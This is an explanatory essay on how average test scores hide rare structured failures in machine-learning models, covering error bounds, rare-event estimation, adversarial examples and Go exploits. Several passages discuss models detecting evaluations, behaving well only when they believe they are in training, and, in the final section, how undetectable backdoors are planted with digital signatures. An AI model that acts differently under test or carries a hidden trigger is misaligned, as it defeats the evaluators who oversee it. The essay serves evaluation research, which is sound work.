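# Average-case test results and rare structured inputs, including inputs that refer to the model or the test

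## What does an average test score leave out?

Developers of systems that learn from data, such as image classifiers and language models, usually judge them by an average, the share of test inputs that the system answers correctly. Theorists of algorithms do something similar when they work out how long a procedure takes on a typical input. Averages are easy to obtain and compare, and for many purposes they are what a user wants to know. But a good average limits only the total amount of error, and the errors may all fall on one small family of inputs that have something in common. In some of these families, the inputs refer to the system or its test. For example, a language model may have to grade an essay that it wrote, a prompt may reveal that a test is under way, or someone may ask an algorithm about its own mistakes.

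### An average over which inputs?

To compute an average, testers must decide how often each possible input should appear. The *test distribution* is the probability distribution from which they draw inputs. The *weight* of a set of inputs is its probability under that distribution (mathematicians call this the set's measure). If one test question in twenty is about medicine, medical questions have a weight of 5%.

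The score depends on these weights as well as on the system. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with an imaginary classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester tries it on 900 cats and 100 dogs and correctly reports an accuracy of 94%. A second uses 900 dogs and 100 cats and, also correctly, reports 86%. The same classifier would score 90.7% on photographs taken at random in Germany, which has about three dogs for every four cats.

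An *average-case guarantee* is a bound on the error averaged over a stated distribution, for instance "on inputs drawn in this way, the system errs at most 1% of the time". A test score estimates such an average, with a precision that depends on the sample size. A *worst-case guarantee* is a bound that holds for every allowed input. Roughgarden (2020) explains in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* that worst-case guarantees are attractive because users no longer need to understand which inputs matter for their application. For many problems, however, no good worst-case guarantee exists, or the only true one is far too pessimistic. The simplex method, a standard procedure for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, routinely solves problems with millions of variables, but in 1972 Klee and Minty constructed problems on which its running time grows exponentially.

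### How much error can a subset hold?

Suppose a system has error rate R under the test distribution. Choose any subset S of the inputs, and let p be its weight. Write a for the error rate on inputs inside S and b for the error rate on all the others. This is the ordinary notion of error within a group, which Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, define as the expected loss given that the input belongs to the group. An input lands in S with probability p and outside it with probability 1 − p, so the total error splits into two parts:

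R = p·a + (1 − p)·b

The second part cannot be negative. So p·a is at most R, and dividing by p gives a ≤ R/p. An error rate also cannot exceed 1. Putting the two together:

a ≤ the smaller of 1 and R/p

Nobody can improve on this limit without further information about the system. If R is smaller than p, a system could make all its mistakes inside S, and its error rate in S would be R/p. If R is at least as large as p, it could get every input in S wrong. Guarantees for groups involve the same division by weight. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) bounds the product of a group's weight and its excess error (its error beyond that of the best available rule for the group) by a number ε. For a group of weight γ or more, the excess error can then be as large as ε/γ.

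The limit is informative for large subsets. A system with 1% error overall can have at most 2% error on a subset that makes up half the inputs, and at most 20% on one that makes up 5%. For subsets that make up 1% or less, the limit is 100%, which rules out nothing. To guarantee at most 10% error on a subset that makes up 0.1% of the inputs, the system must be right at least 99.99% of the time overall.

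Real classifiers need not come close to the limit, but they can still do much worse on a subset than they do overall. In *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Paterson, Calinescu and Picardi (2019) tested a network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, and it misread 0.87% of them. They then scored each image by how closely the network's internal activity resembled its activity on the training images, and set aside the 356 images with unusually low scores. The network misread 40 of those, or about 11%, compared with about 0.5% of the remaining 9,644. The subset made up 3.56% of the test images, so the limit on its error rate was about 24%. Someone whose handwriting resembled the images in the subset would therefore have met errors about thirteen times as often as the overall rate.

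### A subset on which the model is always wrong

Suppose a model is 99% accurate overall but wrong on every input in a subset S, which makes up 0.1% of the test distribution. Among 100,000 test inputs, about 100 will come from S, and the model gets all of them wrong. It makes about 900 more mistakes on the other 99,900 inputs, an error rate of about 0.9%. The total is about 1,000 mistakes, which gives an overall accuracy of 99%.

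A second model that is wrong on 1% of inputs both inside and outside S would have the same score as the first, even though it gets 99 out of 100 inputs in S right and the first gets none. If the developers of the first model corrected all its mistakes on S, its accuracy would rise only from 99.0% to 99.1%.

The difference appears when the mix of inputs changes. If S makes up half of the inputs in actual use, the first model is still wrong on all of S and right on about 99.1% of the rest, so its accuracy is half of 99.1%, or about 49.55%.

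| Share of S among the inputs in use | Model wrong on all of S | Model with errors spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (as in the test) | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 98.1% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 89.2% | 99.0% |
| 50% | 49.55% | 99.0% |

Neither model changes from one row to the next. The calculation assumes that the error rates inside and outside S stay constant as the proportion of inputs from S changes, which is reasonable if users' inputs from S resemble the testers'.

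Even without distribution shift, a subset with a weight of only 0.1% contributes about a million inputs to every billion requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that a model can give safe responses throughout a small trial and then reveal dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests. Whether a million errors in a billion are tolerable depends on how much harm each one does.

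### What "structured" adds to "rare"

The arithmetic so far doesn't depend on what the inputs in S have in common. If they have nothing in common, the change of mix in the table would be hard to bring about, because filling half a workload with inputs from S would require a list of them.

A *rare structured subset* has small weight under the test distribution, but a short rule describes its members. A well-known example is an already sorted list given to QuickSort, a procedure that chooses one item as a pivot, moves smaller items in front of it and larger ones behind it, and then treats each part in the same way. The simplest version always chooses the first item. Roughgarden (2020) notes in *Distributional Analysis* that this version is fast on almost all inputs but slow on sorted lists. The first item in a sorted list is the smallest, so each round puts one item in place and leaves all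 the others to sort. Sorting 1,000 items then takes 499,500 comparisons, compared with an average of about 11,000 over all possible orderings. If every ordering is equally likely, the sorted one has a weight of one in 1,000 factorial, a number with more than 2,500 digits, so it has no noticeable effect on the average. But sorted lists are easy to produce, and people often ask computers to sort lists that are already in order.

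An input that a short rule can produce may be rare in a test but common in use. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, observe that very rare bad inputs can become much more likely when the distribution changes, especially when an adversary chooses the change. Their example is the jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a language model's safety training. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, call the rarity of a failure "often relative" and include accidental shifts as well. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, describe a classifier of lung images that gains overall accuracy by concentrating its errors on an aggressive but less common cancer. A hospital that specialises in that cancer would encounter those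 errors regularly.

Failures also tend to cluster on inputs that share a structure, because whatever defeats the system on one of them is likely to defeat it on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. If each try failed independently, a model with that accuracy would get all four variants right on four tries each, sixteen answers in all, for only about 52% to 72% of the families. The five models did so for 85.8% of families on average. This is well below their single-try scores, as Kelly and colleagues stress, but well above what independent failures would produce, so the mistakes must be concentrated in particular families. Across the benchmark, 73% of wrong answers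 concerned visual perception.

The rule that picks out a subset may be short and still unknown to the testers. Paterson and colleagues showed nine small groups of volunteers the fours that their score had marked as most unusual, next to the most usual ones. Eight groups noticed that the unusual fours had a closed, triangular top. When the researchers went back to the training data, they found that only 377 of 5,842 fours had this form. A rule as simple as "fours with a closed top" had been sitting in a famous data set, and it took a purpose-built score and some patient looking to find it. (The 11% error rate belongs to the images that the score picked out, which are not all closed fours.)

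### Inputs that refer to the system or the test

A *self-referential input* contains or concerns the system's own outputs, errors or predictions, or the test the system is undergoing. Most test sets contain few such inputs, and a short rule describes them, so they can form rare structured subsets in the sense above. The R/p limit allows for failure on these inputs but does not imply it. Finding out whether a given system fails on them requires a proof or an experiment.

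Such inputs come in three kinds. In the first, the model judges its own output, as when a developer asks a language model which of two summaries is better and the model wrote one of them. In the second, the input reveals the test. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave models harmful requests and told them that a grader would assess the response. In the third, the question concerns the model's own errors or predictions. In one example from *Looking Inward* (2024), the experimenter asks a model whether its output for some other input would be even or odd. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) has models estimate, among other things, how likely they are to refuse a question.

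A result about one kind of input can't substitute for results about the others, even if all of them are grouped under "self-awareness". A model can favour its own summary because of the style, without any sign that it recognises the author. It can also react to signs of a test when none of its own writing is present. To predict its own answer to another question, it needs a different kind of information, about how it would behave on an input it is not currently answering.

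In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models separate tasks for recognising their own text, judging the limits of their own knowledge and telling an evaluation from ordinary use. They warn that aggregate scores obscure gaps between abilities, noting that the models' scores vary more within each of four broad areas than overall. This is weak evidence by itself, because averaging several imperfectly related scores narrows the spread anyway.

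More directly, Nayan and colleagues compared several measures of *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, across 37 models with publicly downloadable parameters. Of 15 correlations between the measures, only one was statistically significant. With so few models, the lack of a significant correlation doesn't prove that two abilities are unrelated, but it is a poor basis for inferring one from the other. Self-prediction seems similarly uneven, since *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that skill at it does not simply transfer from one model or task to another. *Know Thyself?* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed even on the narrower question of whether models recognise their own writing.

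If measures of the same kind of self-reference cannot substitute for one another, inferences from one kind to another are even less reliable. An experiment in which language models overrate their own summaries is not, by itself, a reason to expect those models to behave differently when they detect a test. Likewise, a model that behaves exactly the same in tests as in ordinary use may still be very bad at predicting its own mistakes.

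## How much can random testing show about a rare subset?

If a result for one family of inputs is weak evidence about another, testers need evidence from each family separately. Testers usually draw inputs at random from the test distribution, where each family appears only in proportion to its probability, so evidence about a rare family builds up slowly.

### No failures in n trials

Suppose a tester draws n prompts independently and the model handles all of them correctly. If the model's true failure rate is r, a clean run like this has probability (1 − r)^n. The higher the rate, the luckier the run. By convention, statisticians stop accepting luck as an explanation when its probability falls below 5%, so the highest rate they would still consider possible solves

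(1 − r)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, and so

r ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, if n trials produce no failures, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 patients. After 100 operations without the complication, a surgeon can rule out only rates above about 3%. Likewise, after 1,000 prompts without a failure, the overall failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

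The same derivation applies within a subset S, but n counts only the tested inputs that belong to S. If a random prompt has a 0.1% chance of belonging to S, a thousand random prompts contain one such input on average, and the probability that they contain none is 0.999^1,000, or 37%. When they contain none, the model's behaviour on S has no effect on the test result.

If one prompt in a thousand belongs to the rare subset, 10,000 random prompts will include about ten cases. If the model handles all ten correctly, its failure rate r on the subset could still be as high as 26%, the 95% upper confidence limit given by (1 − r)^10 = 0.05. (The 3/n shortcut would give 30%, but ten cases are too few for it.) Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 cases without a failure, because 0.99^299 is just below 0.05. Collecting that many cases takes about 299,000 random prompts.

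| Random prompts | Expected cases from S | Chance of no case at all | Upper limit on the failure rate in S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 100 | practically zero | 3% |
| 299,000 | 299 | practically zero | 1% |

The last column assumes that exactly the expected number of cases turns up and that the model gets them all right.

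The R/p limit from the previous section gives nearly the same result. Ten thousand prompts without a failure put the overall failure rate R below 0.03%, and dividing by S's weight of 0.1% limits the failure rate within S to 30%. So the tester gains very little by identifying which prompts came from S. Only more cases from S would lower the limit, and a tester who can describe S can write them on purpose.

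Random testing is better at catching a model that is wrong on all of S. The model in the earlier example is 99% accurate overall and always wrong on S. In 3,000 random prompts it makes about 30 mistakes, and there is a 95% probability that at least one comes from S. But on average only three come from S, and the score doesn't distinguish them from the other 27.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule's pessimism compounds when testers combine several of its limits. Suppose they test ten subsets of equal weight separately, and each passes all 300 of its cases. Each subset's failure rate has an upper limit of 1%, so the average of the ten limits is also 1%. But the 3,000 clean cases together put the average failure rate below 0.1%. That lower limit applies only to the average, so the limit for any single subset is still 1%.

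### Why training neglects the same inputs

Training data usually come from a similar random draw, and training usually minimises the average *loss*, a numerical penalty for wrong or unsure predictions. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) shows that if learning a rule lowers the loss by Δ on a subset of weight π and changes nothing elsewhere, the average loss falls by π·Δ.

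Donoway and colleagues measure loss in bits, where saving one bit means doubling the probability that the model gives to the right answer. If S has a weight of 0.1%, a rule that saves a full bit on every input in S lowers the average loss by 0.001 bits. A minor stylistic habit that saves 0.01 bits on every input lowers it ten times as much. The calculation shows how little the training objective rewards learning the rule. But it is a toy model, as they stress, and it doesn't show whether a large network will learn the rule anyway.

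A program may need surprisingly few rare examples to learn from, though. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) use the example of face detection in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*. From typical photographs, a program can learn that faces have an oval outline, eyes, a nose and a mouth. A watermelon with marks that look like eyes is a rare non-face, and typical photographs don't determine how to classify it. Suppose a fraction λ of the training examples are rare in this way, and the goal is an error of at most ε on the typical examples and on the rare ones. If λ is smaller than ε, a program can reach an average error of ε while getting every rare example wrong.

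The obvious remedy is to collect so much data that the rare examples could teach the whole task by themselves. This takes on the order of d/(λε) examples, where d (the VC dimension) measures how varied the available rules are. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler prove that, leaving out logarithmic factors, a number of this order is enough:

d/ε + d₁/(cλ)

Here d₁ is the same measure of variety, but only for rules that already do well on typical examples, which is often a much smaller collection. The number c marks a gap in these rules' errors on rare examples, each of which is either at most ε or more than c. In the face example, a wrong rule overlooks at least one of four features. If each oversight causes errors on at least an eighth of the rare examples, then c is 1/8, and for a target error of 1% the factor 1/ε = 100 shrinks to 1/c = 8. Fewer rare examples are needed because the typical examples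 have already ruled out many of the wrong rules.

The theorem covers only a learner that gets every training example right, including the rare ones, and a low average loss doesn't ensure that. In an experiment with about 274,000 image crops, Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler trained a small network on random batches of 64. After 14,000 passes through the data, it still misclassified 0.13% of the training images. At that point, about eleven batches in twelve contained no misclassified images. Their alternative method picks half of each batch at random and half by difficulty. It had no training errors left after about 30 passes, and its error on new images was 0.14%, compared with 0.35% for training on random batches alone.

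However, they made the conditions favourable by first discarding every image that a network of the same design got wrong, which guaranteed that a perfect fit existed. In ordinary data, some of the most difficult examples are mislabelled, and a method that focuses on difficult examples will focus on those too unless the developer uses the precautions against outliers described in the paper.

### Estimating a probability without waiting for a failure

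If a failure has a probability of one in a million or less, even the 299,000 prompts above would usually not produce it. Researchers call estimating such small probabilities *low-probability estimation*. The goal is to estimate how likely a model's output is to have a given property when the input comes from a stated distribution.

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (Alignment Research Center, 2024) argues for estimating the probability of failure without having to find a failing input. Developers mostly look for dangerous behaviour by searching for inputs that cause it. If they find none, the model may never fail, or it may fail too rarely for the search to succeed. Suppose a failure occurs only when twenty features inside the network are active at once, and each is active on one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, the probability of failure is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40.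 Nobody will ever come across such an input, but a few thousand ordinary inputs are enough to measure how often each feature is active.

Assuming independence can make these estimates wrong. The Center gives a counterexample to its simplest approach, which models a network one layer at a time. In the example, a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, then computes the same function again and checks that the two answers agree. They always agree, but an estimator that doesn't detect the repeated computation will treat the answers as independent coin flips and put the probability of agreement at one half. Partly for this reason, the Center considers the layer-by-layer framework fundamentally flawed. It also acknowledges that accurate estimates for arbitrary functions are computationally infeasible, and hopes instead for estimates good enough to detect a system that sometimes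 causes harm deliberately.

Wu and Hilton tested two approaches in 2024. One of these, *importance sampling*, draws inputs from a substitute distribution in which failures are common, then corrects for the difference. Suppose the failing inputs have a total probability of one in a million, and the substitute produces each of them 100,000 times as often as the original distribution does. One draw in ten is then a failure. The tester counts each failure as 1/100,000 of a failure, so the average comes out at the correct one in a million. In general, an input with probability p(x) under the original distribution and q(x) under the substitute counts p(x)/q(x) times. The method needs a good substitute, and finding one is at least as hard as finding a failing input.

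*Activation extrapolation* avoids that search. The tester runs the model on ordinary inputs, records its activations (the numbers it computes internally), fits a probability distribution to them and calculates the probability of activations that would produce a failure. Wu and Hilton's main version splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This produces n² artificial activations from n recorded ones, on the assumption that the two parts are independent.

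They tried these methods on three small language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens (words or pieces of words) from eight distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or fragments of Python code. The "failure" was a harmless event in which the model predicted one particular token next. For each model and distribution, they chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, as measured by brute force with 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) samples. Each method could run the model only 2^16 (65,536) times. Importance sampling did best, and the recombination method beat a simpler extrapolation that was barely better than a constant guess.

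Importance sampling isn't always the better method, however. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. Importance sampling fails here because no search will find an input that yields a chosen code, but anyone can estimate the probability of that code by treating the codes as random.

### A new scoring rule, and estimates by levels

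Comparing such methods requires a way to score errors in their probability estimates, and the choice of score affects how the methods rank. Wu and Hilton used a loss that is infinite when the estimate is zero, and importance sampling often returns zero when it finds no failing input. They therefore passed each method's estimates through a fitted curve before scoring them. But fitting the curve required the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have in practice.

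In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu proposed a loss that needs no such repair. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

B(q, p) = ∫ from q to p of (t − q)·(t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at p = 0, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, the loss penalizes both about equally. At α = 2, it penalizes an estimate ten times too low nearly five times as much as one ten times too high. For any α, the loss is lowest when the estimate is exactly right. When averaging over many events, Parulekar and Liu also weight each event so that a tenfold error counts about equally whether the event's probability is one in 100,000 or one in a billion.

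Their estimation method splits a rare event into a series of less rare ones. It scores a collection of activations by how close the target token is to being the model's top choice. It discards those below a threshold, copies the rest, and makes small random changes to the copies, rejecting any change that would take a copy below the threshold. Then it raises the threshold and repeats until the target token is the top choice. The estimate is the product of the shares kept at each level. If one in ten is kept at each of six levels, the estimate is one in a million, even though no level required sampling anything rarer than one in ten.

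On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the method of levels had the lowest loss for the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the recombination method for the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, the recombination method did best. It tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events, which helps its score under this penalty but hurts it when the penalties are about equal. Importance sampling, which did best in 2024, fell behind because its estimates for the rarest tokens often dropped to zero. Much of its earlier lead may therefore have come from the fitted curve.

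These results are for very small models and single tokens, and even the reference values are imprecise for the rarest events. For a one-in-a-billion event, 4.3 billion samples contain only about four occurrences, which leaves a relative error of about 48%. The method of levels can also produce activations that no actual text would produce.

### Estimates for larger models

Work on larger models mostly studies how a model's responses vary. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) fixes a single query and estimates how often random sampling produces a harmful answer. The method alters the model's activations to make it less safe, samples answers from the altered model, and reweights them as in importance sampling. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The estimate applies only to that query, not to a differently worded one.

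Jones and colleagues instead forecast across queries. For each query in a small test, they measure the probability p that a response shows the unwanted behaviour and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). Under extreme-value theory, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly linearly as the score rises, among the highest scores. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst among 90,000 in their tests of dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

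This reasoning is weak for a rare structured subset because the line can reflect only the kinds of query that produced the ten highest scores. If S has a weight of 0.1%, a test of 1,000 queries has a 37% chance of including nothing from S. The forecast then extrapolates from the other inputs, so it would look reassuring for a model that behaves badly on S and well everywhere else.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies the method of levels to prompts, which requires no access to a model's internals. The researchers turn random numbers into strings of 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a small helper model, and look for prompts that produce extremely long responses. From 1,000 prompts they keep the 100 with the longest responses, vary those to get 900 more, and repeat with a higher threshold. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high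 reasoning effort, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then 8,118 and finally 20,000. Using 3,700 prompts, they estimated the probability of a response that long at about 0.03%. Random sampling would have produced about one such response from as many prompts. In four configurations where the researchers could check the probability directly, the average estimates agreed with the result, but they make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

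### A probability under which distribution?

When Eshra and colleagues replaced the helper model, and with it the distribution of prompts, some estimates changed by a factor of more than 50. The probability of an overlong response from Nemotron-Nano-9B, an open model from NVIDIA, was 54.5% with the model's own vocabulary and 0.93% with that of a small Qwen model. Changing the helper can also change comparisons between models. Two recent open models produced repetitive output at similar rates with one helper (5.7% and 5.0%), but with another, the first was seven times as likely as the second to produce it. Each estimate depends on the distribution of prompts as well as the model, so these differences don't mean the estimates were wrong, but the researchers caution against reading any of them as a rate in actual use.

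Software testers face the same restriction when they draw random inputs from an *operational profile*, a distribution meant to resemble real use. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound on how many random tests a program needs before further ones are unlikely to reach new parts of its code. The bound covers only code that inputs from the chosen distribution have a realistic chance of reaching, so a branch that runs only on rare inputs can remain untested after that many tests.

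Even a perfect estimate of the overall failure rate doesn't give the rate for a user whose inputs come mostly from one subset. To calculate that rate, a tester has to know which inputs are in the subset, what share of all inputs they make up, and what share of the failures they cause. Importance sampling and levels over prompts produce failing inputs, from which a person may be able to guess what the failures have in common, whereas activation extrapolation produces only the estimate.

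Testers can choose a broader distribution that gives every conceivable input some weight. Wu and Hilton suggest this for detecting a model that behaves well only when it believes it is in training. The Alignment Research Center notes that a uniform distribution over all inputs is certain to include the dangerous ones but may represent the realistic ones very poorly. A narrower distribution can leave out the dangerous inputs altogether. The Center's example is a system that waits for someone to publish the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. If the testers cannot produce that solution and their distribution gives it no weight, the correct estimate of the risk from that input is zero.

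## What do adversarial examples show about small regions of error?

Random tests can miss failures that lie very close to the inputs tested. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that neural networks classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong answer. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. They called the altered inputs *adversarial examples*. In one set of pictures, the network AlexNet labelled every altered image an ostrich, although the average change was about 0.65% of the range from black to white.

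Random changes did far less damage than targeted ones. One network in the study read handwritten digits with a test error of 1.64%. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, targeted changes with an average size of 0.058 made it misread every image in its training set. Random noise of size 0.1 made it misread 0% of them, and noise of size 0.3 made it misread 5%. A tester who used only random noise would have called this network robust. Some of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so the errors were not just specific to one training run.

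### Two concentric spheres

Nobody can write down the probability distribution of photographs, so it is hard to say exactly how rare such errors are among them. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), better known by its earlier title, *Adversarial Spheres*, therefore uses an invented problem with a known distribution. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space, given as a list of 500 numbers. Half the points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, and half over a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The network has to decide which sphere a point is on. Adding up the squares of the 500 numbers and checking whether the total is nearer to 1 or to 1.69 always gives the right answer.

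Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million new ones. It made no mistakes, so by the rule of three its error rate was below about 1.5 in 10 million.

They then searched for errors by starting from random points on the inner sphere and moving across the surface in whatever direction made the network's answer worse. The search never left the sphere, so every point it reached was a legitimate input that random sampling could in principle have drawn. It found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. The two closest of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart, so a typical point was much nearer to an error than to any other point in such a sample.

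The number of dimensions mattered a great deal. With 100 dimensions the average distance was about 0.7, and with fewer than 100 the search found no errors, though this doesn't prove that there were none.

### How a tiny set can be close to almost everything

Any direction from the centre of the inner sphere can be called north, and a point's height is its coordinate in that direction. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square is 1/500 on average. A typical height is therefore about 1/√500, or 0.045. Nearly all of the sphere's surface lies close to the equator, whichever direction is chosen as north.

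Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the sphere. By a known theorem of geometry, these errors are farthest from the other points on average when they form a cap, such as one around the north pole. Heights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.045, and 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the middle, so the cap reaches down to a height of 0.104. The sphere has a radius of 1, and a typical point near the equator is only about 0.10 away from the cap. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the surface is about 1.2 away from the average point.

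In general, if the errors have weight μ and the space has n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a bell-curve quantity exceeds with probability μ. The limit doesn't depend on the classifier. It also rises very slowly as errors become rarer. In 500 dimensions, doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 means cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to about one in a million, and one in ten million allows only about 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and the distances they measured were all close to the limit.

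One of the networks was simple enough to show where the errors come from. It rotates the input, multiplies each squared coordinate by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and answers "outer sphere" if the total is more than 1. It makes no errors if all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million examples, 325 were outside that range, yet Gilmer and colleagues estimated the error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. At a typical point on the inner sphere, every squared coordinate is small, so the total is close to the average of the coefficients, and the coefficients that are too high offset those that are too low. But if a point on the inner sphere lies entirely along an axis whose coefficient is 1.2, the total is 1.2 and the network wrongly answers "outer sphere".

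With unlimited training data, the same design learned all 500 coefficients correctly and had no adversarial examples. The theorem limits the distance to the nearest error only if the network makes errors. However, when the researchers started a network from correct coefficients and trained it further, its average loss fell while its worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps the search could find errors.

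### Do real images behave like points on a sphere?

The theorem assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, which isn't true of images. Gilmer and colleagues checked how much this matters for handwritten digits, which vary much more in some directions than in others. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that would contain 1% of digits and lie at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with a similar error rate, 0.7%, had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore have allowed errors about five times as far away, so something else must have brought them closer. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) likewise concluded that geometry is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

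Theory also gives a reason to doubt that adversarial examples are unavoidable. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the data occupy small parts of the space. Natural images probably meet this condition, since people recognise them robustly. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this with the same images at several resolutions. As the resolution rose, each class of images filled an exponentially shrinking share of the space, contrary to what most of the impossibility theorems assume, but adversarial examples still became easier to construct. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

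Researchers have found adversarial examples among realistic inputs, and every error in the sphere experiment was an ordinary member of the test distribution. So adversarial examples can't be fully explained by the idea that networks fail only when an input strays from the kind of data they were trained on, which is one of several other explanations reviewed in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026). For images, the sphere result is best read as a warning about geometry, which is how *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reads it. Even when the error rate is too low to measure, almost every input can be close to an error, but whether this is true of a given system has to be measured.

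### Near typical inputs, or easy to describe

The errors on the sphere matter because they are near typical inputs, so a small change is enough to move almost any input into the error region. A region far from typical inputs can also matter if people can describe it and produce its members at will. The sorted list that slows down QuickSort is an example. Sorting a randomly ordered list of 1,000 items by swapping neighbouring items takes about 250,000 swaps on average, so the sorted list is far from a typical input.

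Self-referential inputs also matter because they are easy to produce. A developer who wants a model to grade its own essays can generate thousands of such requests without searching near other inputs. Because these requests aren't found by such a search, the sphere theorem gives no reason to expect failures on them.

Go-playing programs show that a system with extraordinary average skill can still have a persistent weakness that is easy to describe. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studied KataGo, which plays far better than any human but mishandles certain ring-shaped groups of stones that amateurs easily learn to deal with. KataGo's developers added examples of these positions to its training, after which it never lost to the program that had first exploited the weakness. Tseng and colleagues then retrained that program against the improved KataGo,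 using 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and the retrained program won 92% of its games. In a separate experiment, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, and a newly trained opponent still won 81% of games against the final system when that system did a moderate amount of search before each move. Most of the effective strategies were variations on the same ring, because KataGo had learned to handle the examples it trained on without learning the simple rule that covers them all.

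### Rules that no efficient test can find

In all these cases a determined search found the errors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a search can also have no realistic chance of finding them. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank checks the classifier's accuracy on a random sample of past applications. But a dishonest company could have planted a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that approves any application carrying a secret mark, such as particular final digits in the amount requested.

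The proof uses digital signatures. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The planted rule treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the rule determines the output. Otherwise, the original classifier determines it. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two classifiers differ. This is infeasible if *one-way functions* (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, and most of modern cryptography relies on that assumption. If that assumption holds, anyone can plant such a rule in any classifier, and no efficient tester who lacks the key will find even one input that triggers it.

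The inputs that trigger the backdoor are so rare that the backdoored classifier is as accurate as the original. Yet every input is close to one of them, since someone with the key can turn it into a trigger by changing only a few digits. A short rule also describes the triggers, but neither the rule nor their closeness helps a tester who doesn't have the key.

Someone who reads the classifier's code might notice the signature check in this first construction, even if they could not trigger it. A second construction hides the rule even from testers who see every parameter. It works for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer. For the first kind, it relies on the assumption that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and for the second, it relies on a different hardness assumption. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors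 in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), later work extended the idea to a broader class of networks and to language models, but its constructions are far too inefficient for practical use.

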